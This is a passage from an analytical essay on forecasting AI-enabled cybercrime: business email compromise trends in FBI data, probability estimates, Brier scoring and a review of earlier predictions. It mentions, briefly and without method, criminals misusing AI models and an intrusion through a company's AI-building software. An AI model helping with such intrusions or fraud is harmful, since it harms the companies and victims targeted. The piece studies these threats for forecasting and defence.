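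The rise in 2025 was probably real, and not just a result of more victims complaining. LevelBlue's *BEC Email Trends*, based on the security company's own email monitoring, also reports 15% more attacks that year. It is less clear that AI caused the rise. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose by 52% and those about government impersonation by 87%, so email fraud grew slowly by comparison.

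The forecaster then adjusts the starting figure. As researching targets takes less work, offenders should reach more small victims, and Cisco Talos' *The democratisation of business email compromise fraud* argues that these scams are "for everyone now". The FBI's figures fit that view, since the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 in 2023 to $123,000 in 2025, though a few very large thefts can shift the average. The adjustment should be modest, because the 2025 figures may already include some of AI's effect.

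Two recent findings deserve little weight. CFOtech Australia reports that in every email fraud case LevelBlue investigated from April to June 2026 where the victim had an extra login check, attackers got past it. But victims call in investigators after an attack succeeds, so these cases can't show how many attacks the check stopped. The security company Fortra recorded 16% fewer attacks in August 2026 than in July, which could be an ordinary summer dip.

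| Adjustment (illustrative) | Change | Expected complaints in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the 2023–2025 growth | – | 28,500 |
| More small victims become worth the trouble | +8% | 30,800 |
| Better payment checks and email filtering | −3% | 29,900 |
| Many small victims never tell the FBI | −2% | 29,300 |

The estimate also needs a margin of error. The two known annual changes were −0.2% and +15.5%, which gives a standard deviation of about 11% a year. Over two years that becomes about 16%, or 4,600 complaints, if the changes are independent. If errors follow a bell curve, then:

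chance of at least 28,000 = Φ((29,300 − 28,000) ÷ 4,600) ≈ 61%

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. Two annual changes are far too few to give a reliable margin, so the forecaster rounds the result to 60%.

The resolution rule has to cover awkward cases in advance. The forecast resolves on the first figure the FBI publishes for "BEC" in its annual report for 2027, and excludes the separate "Real Estate" category. If the FBI merges or redefines the category without giving a comparable figure, or publishes nothing by the end of 2028, the forecast is void. The FBI changed its categories in the 2025 report, adding one for charity fraud and no longer counting crimes against children as a separate crime type.

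Complaints that mention AI would be a poor target for a forecast on their own, because victims usually can't tell who or what wrote a well-written email. The FBI acknowledges that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved in scams. In 2025, 135 email fraud complaints mentioned AI, about 0.5% of the total, with losses of $30.3 million. News coverage alone could double that count by prompting more victims to mention AI. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the FBI's 2025 report was also the first of its annual reports to separate out AI-related losses, so there is no earlier year to compare.

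A forecast that counts all complaints could come true for reasons unrelated to AI. A second question would help, such as whether the average loss will fall below $115,000 in 2027. If AI is making smaller victims profitable, complaints should rise while the average loss falls.

Once the answer is known, the Brier score measures how far off the forecast was:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

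The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

| Forecast | Score if there are at least 28,000 | Score if there are fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, with the adjustments | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 55%, from the past trend alone | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 50%, a coin toss | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The middle row is the useful comparison because it shows whether the adjustments improved on simply extending the trend. One result can't settle that, since even a good forecaster's 60% forecasts should fail four times in ten. If 60% is exactly right, the average score over many such questions will be 0.24, barely better than always forecasting 50%. Forecasters therefore need a long record that includes questions where they can justify a probability much further from 50%.

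### Events that break a trend

Forecasters are more likely to overrate arrests than any other shock. In 2025 the FBI's 13 joint operations with Indian police against fraudulent call centres led to about 175 arrests. Complaints about the two main kinds of call-centre fraud still rose by about 50%, from 53,369 in 2024 to 80,218 in 2025. They might have risen even more without the arrests, but anyone who had forecast that the arrests would make complaints fall would have been badly wrong. Arrests should matter more if they remove something offenders can't easily replace, such as a laundering network that many of them share.

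A new open-weight model could change offenders' methods and the indicators at the same time. Axios reports that the hackers whose records Talos recovered mostly used closed models. If an open model became as good and as easy to run, many offenders might switch. Prices for workarounds and counts of banned accounts could then both fall even as AI crime grew.

Layoffs could push skilled people towards crime, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be the most important way AI disrupts cybercrime. From mid-2025 they saw growing anxiety on forums about programming jobs, and one freelance web developer complained that he couldn't find clients however hard he advertised. But AI also lowers what criminals will pay for code, so a laid-off programmer may find little demand from them either. The greater danger is probably a programmer who uses agents to run a fraud alone, because that person would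 have the judgement that most beginners lack. Evidence of this would have to come from the work histories of people police arrest, since forum members can invent theirs.

A forecaster can include a shock by estimating the probability of an outcome with and without it. Suppose a shock has a 20% chance of happening, and 28,000 email fraud complaints are 80% likely with it and 55% likely without it. The combined forecast is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 60%. If the shock happens, the forecaster already has a revised figure of 80% and doesn't have to invent one amid alarming headlines. The original 60% forecast should stay on the record and receive its own score.

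### How earlier forecasts did

Many predictions about AI crime are hard to score because they lack dates. TrendAI's *The Next Phase of Cybercrime*, published alongside a security company's predictions for 2026, describes a near term, a medium term and a long term without saying when any of them begins. It also predicts a "nexus event", a rapid surge in adoption after a leading criminal group shows that fully automated systems are profitable. It doesn't date this event or define "rapid", so the prediction can never be proved wrong.

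Some of its other claims are specific enough to judge roughly. The table also includes an expectation, which Hughes and colleagues found in earlier reports, that attackers would start breaking into companies through the companies' own AI systems.

| Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People with little skill will run criminal campaigns | One breached 14 companies, but most beginners on forums got little from AI | Partly right |
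| Frauds that used to lose money will become profitable | Average email fraud losses fell, but nobody has shown that AI was the cause | Leaning right |
| Criminal systems will rebuild themselves after a takedown | A Russian espionage group automated the rebuilding of its malware, but not its whole operation | Not yet shown |
| Companies' AI systems will become a way in | Forum users barely discussed it, but the JADEPUFFER agent got in through software for building AI applications | Partly right |

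None of these can receive a Brier score, because none included a probability. The verdicts are also generous, since the person judging a vague claim can easily find something that fits it.

Dupont was more careful when he told Help Net Security in 2026 that scammers would probably profit from AI sooner than malware writers. He called this a "very uncertain assessment" and gave reasons, including that companies have more AI-based protection than individuals. The forum evidence since then mostly supports his forecast. But he didn't give a date or say how to measure profit, so a critic could still cite the ransomware seller who depended on Claude as a counterexample.

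Most such predictions would be testable with another sentence or two. The "nexus event", for instance, could mean that the share of randomly sampled intrusions carried out by agents rises from below 10% to above 30% within a twelve-month period before the end of 2028. TrendAI's researchers might prefer other numbers, but any specific numbers would let readers check whether the prediction came true.
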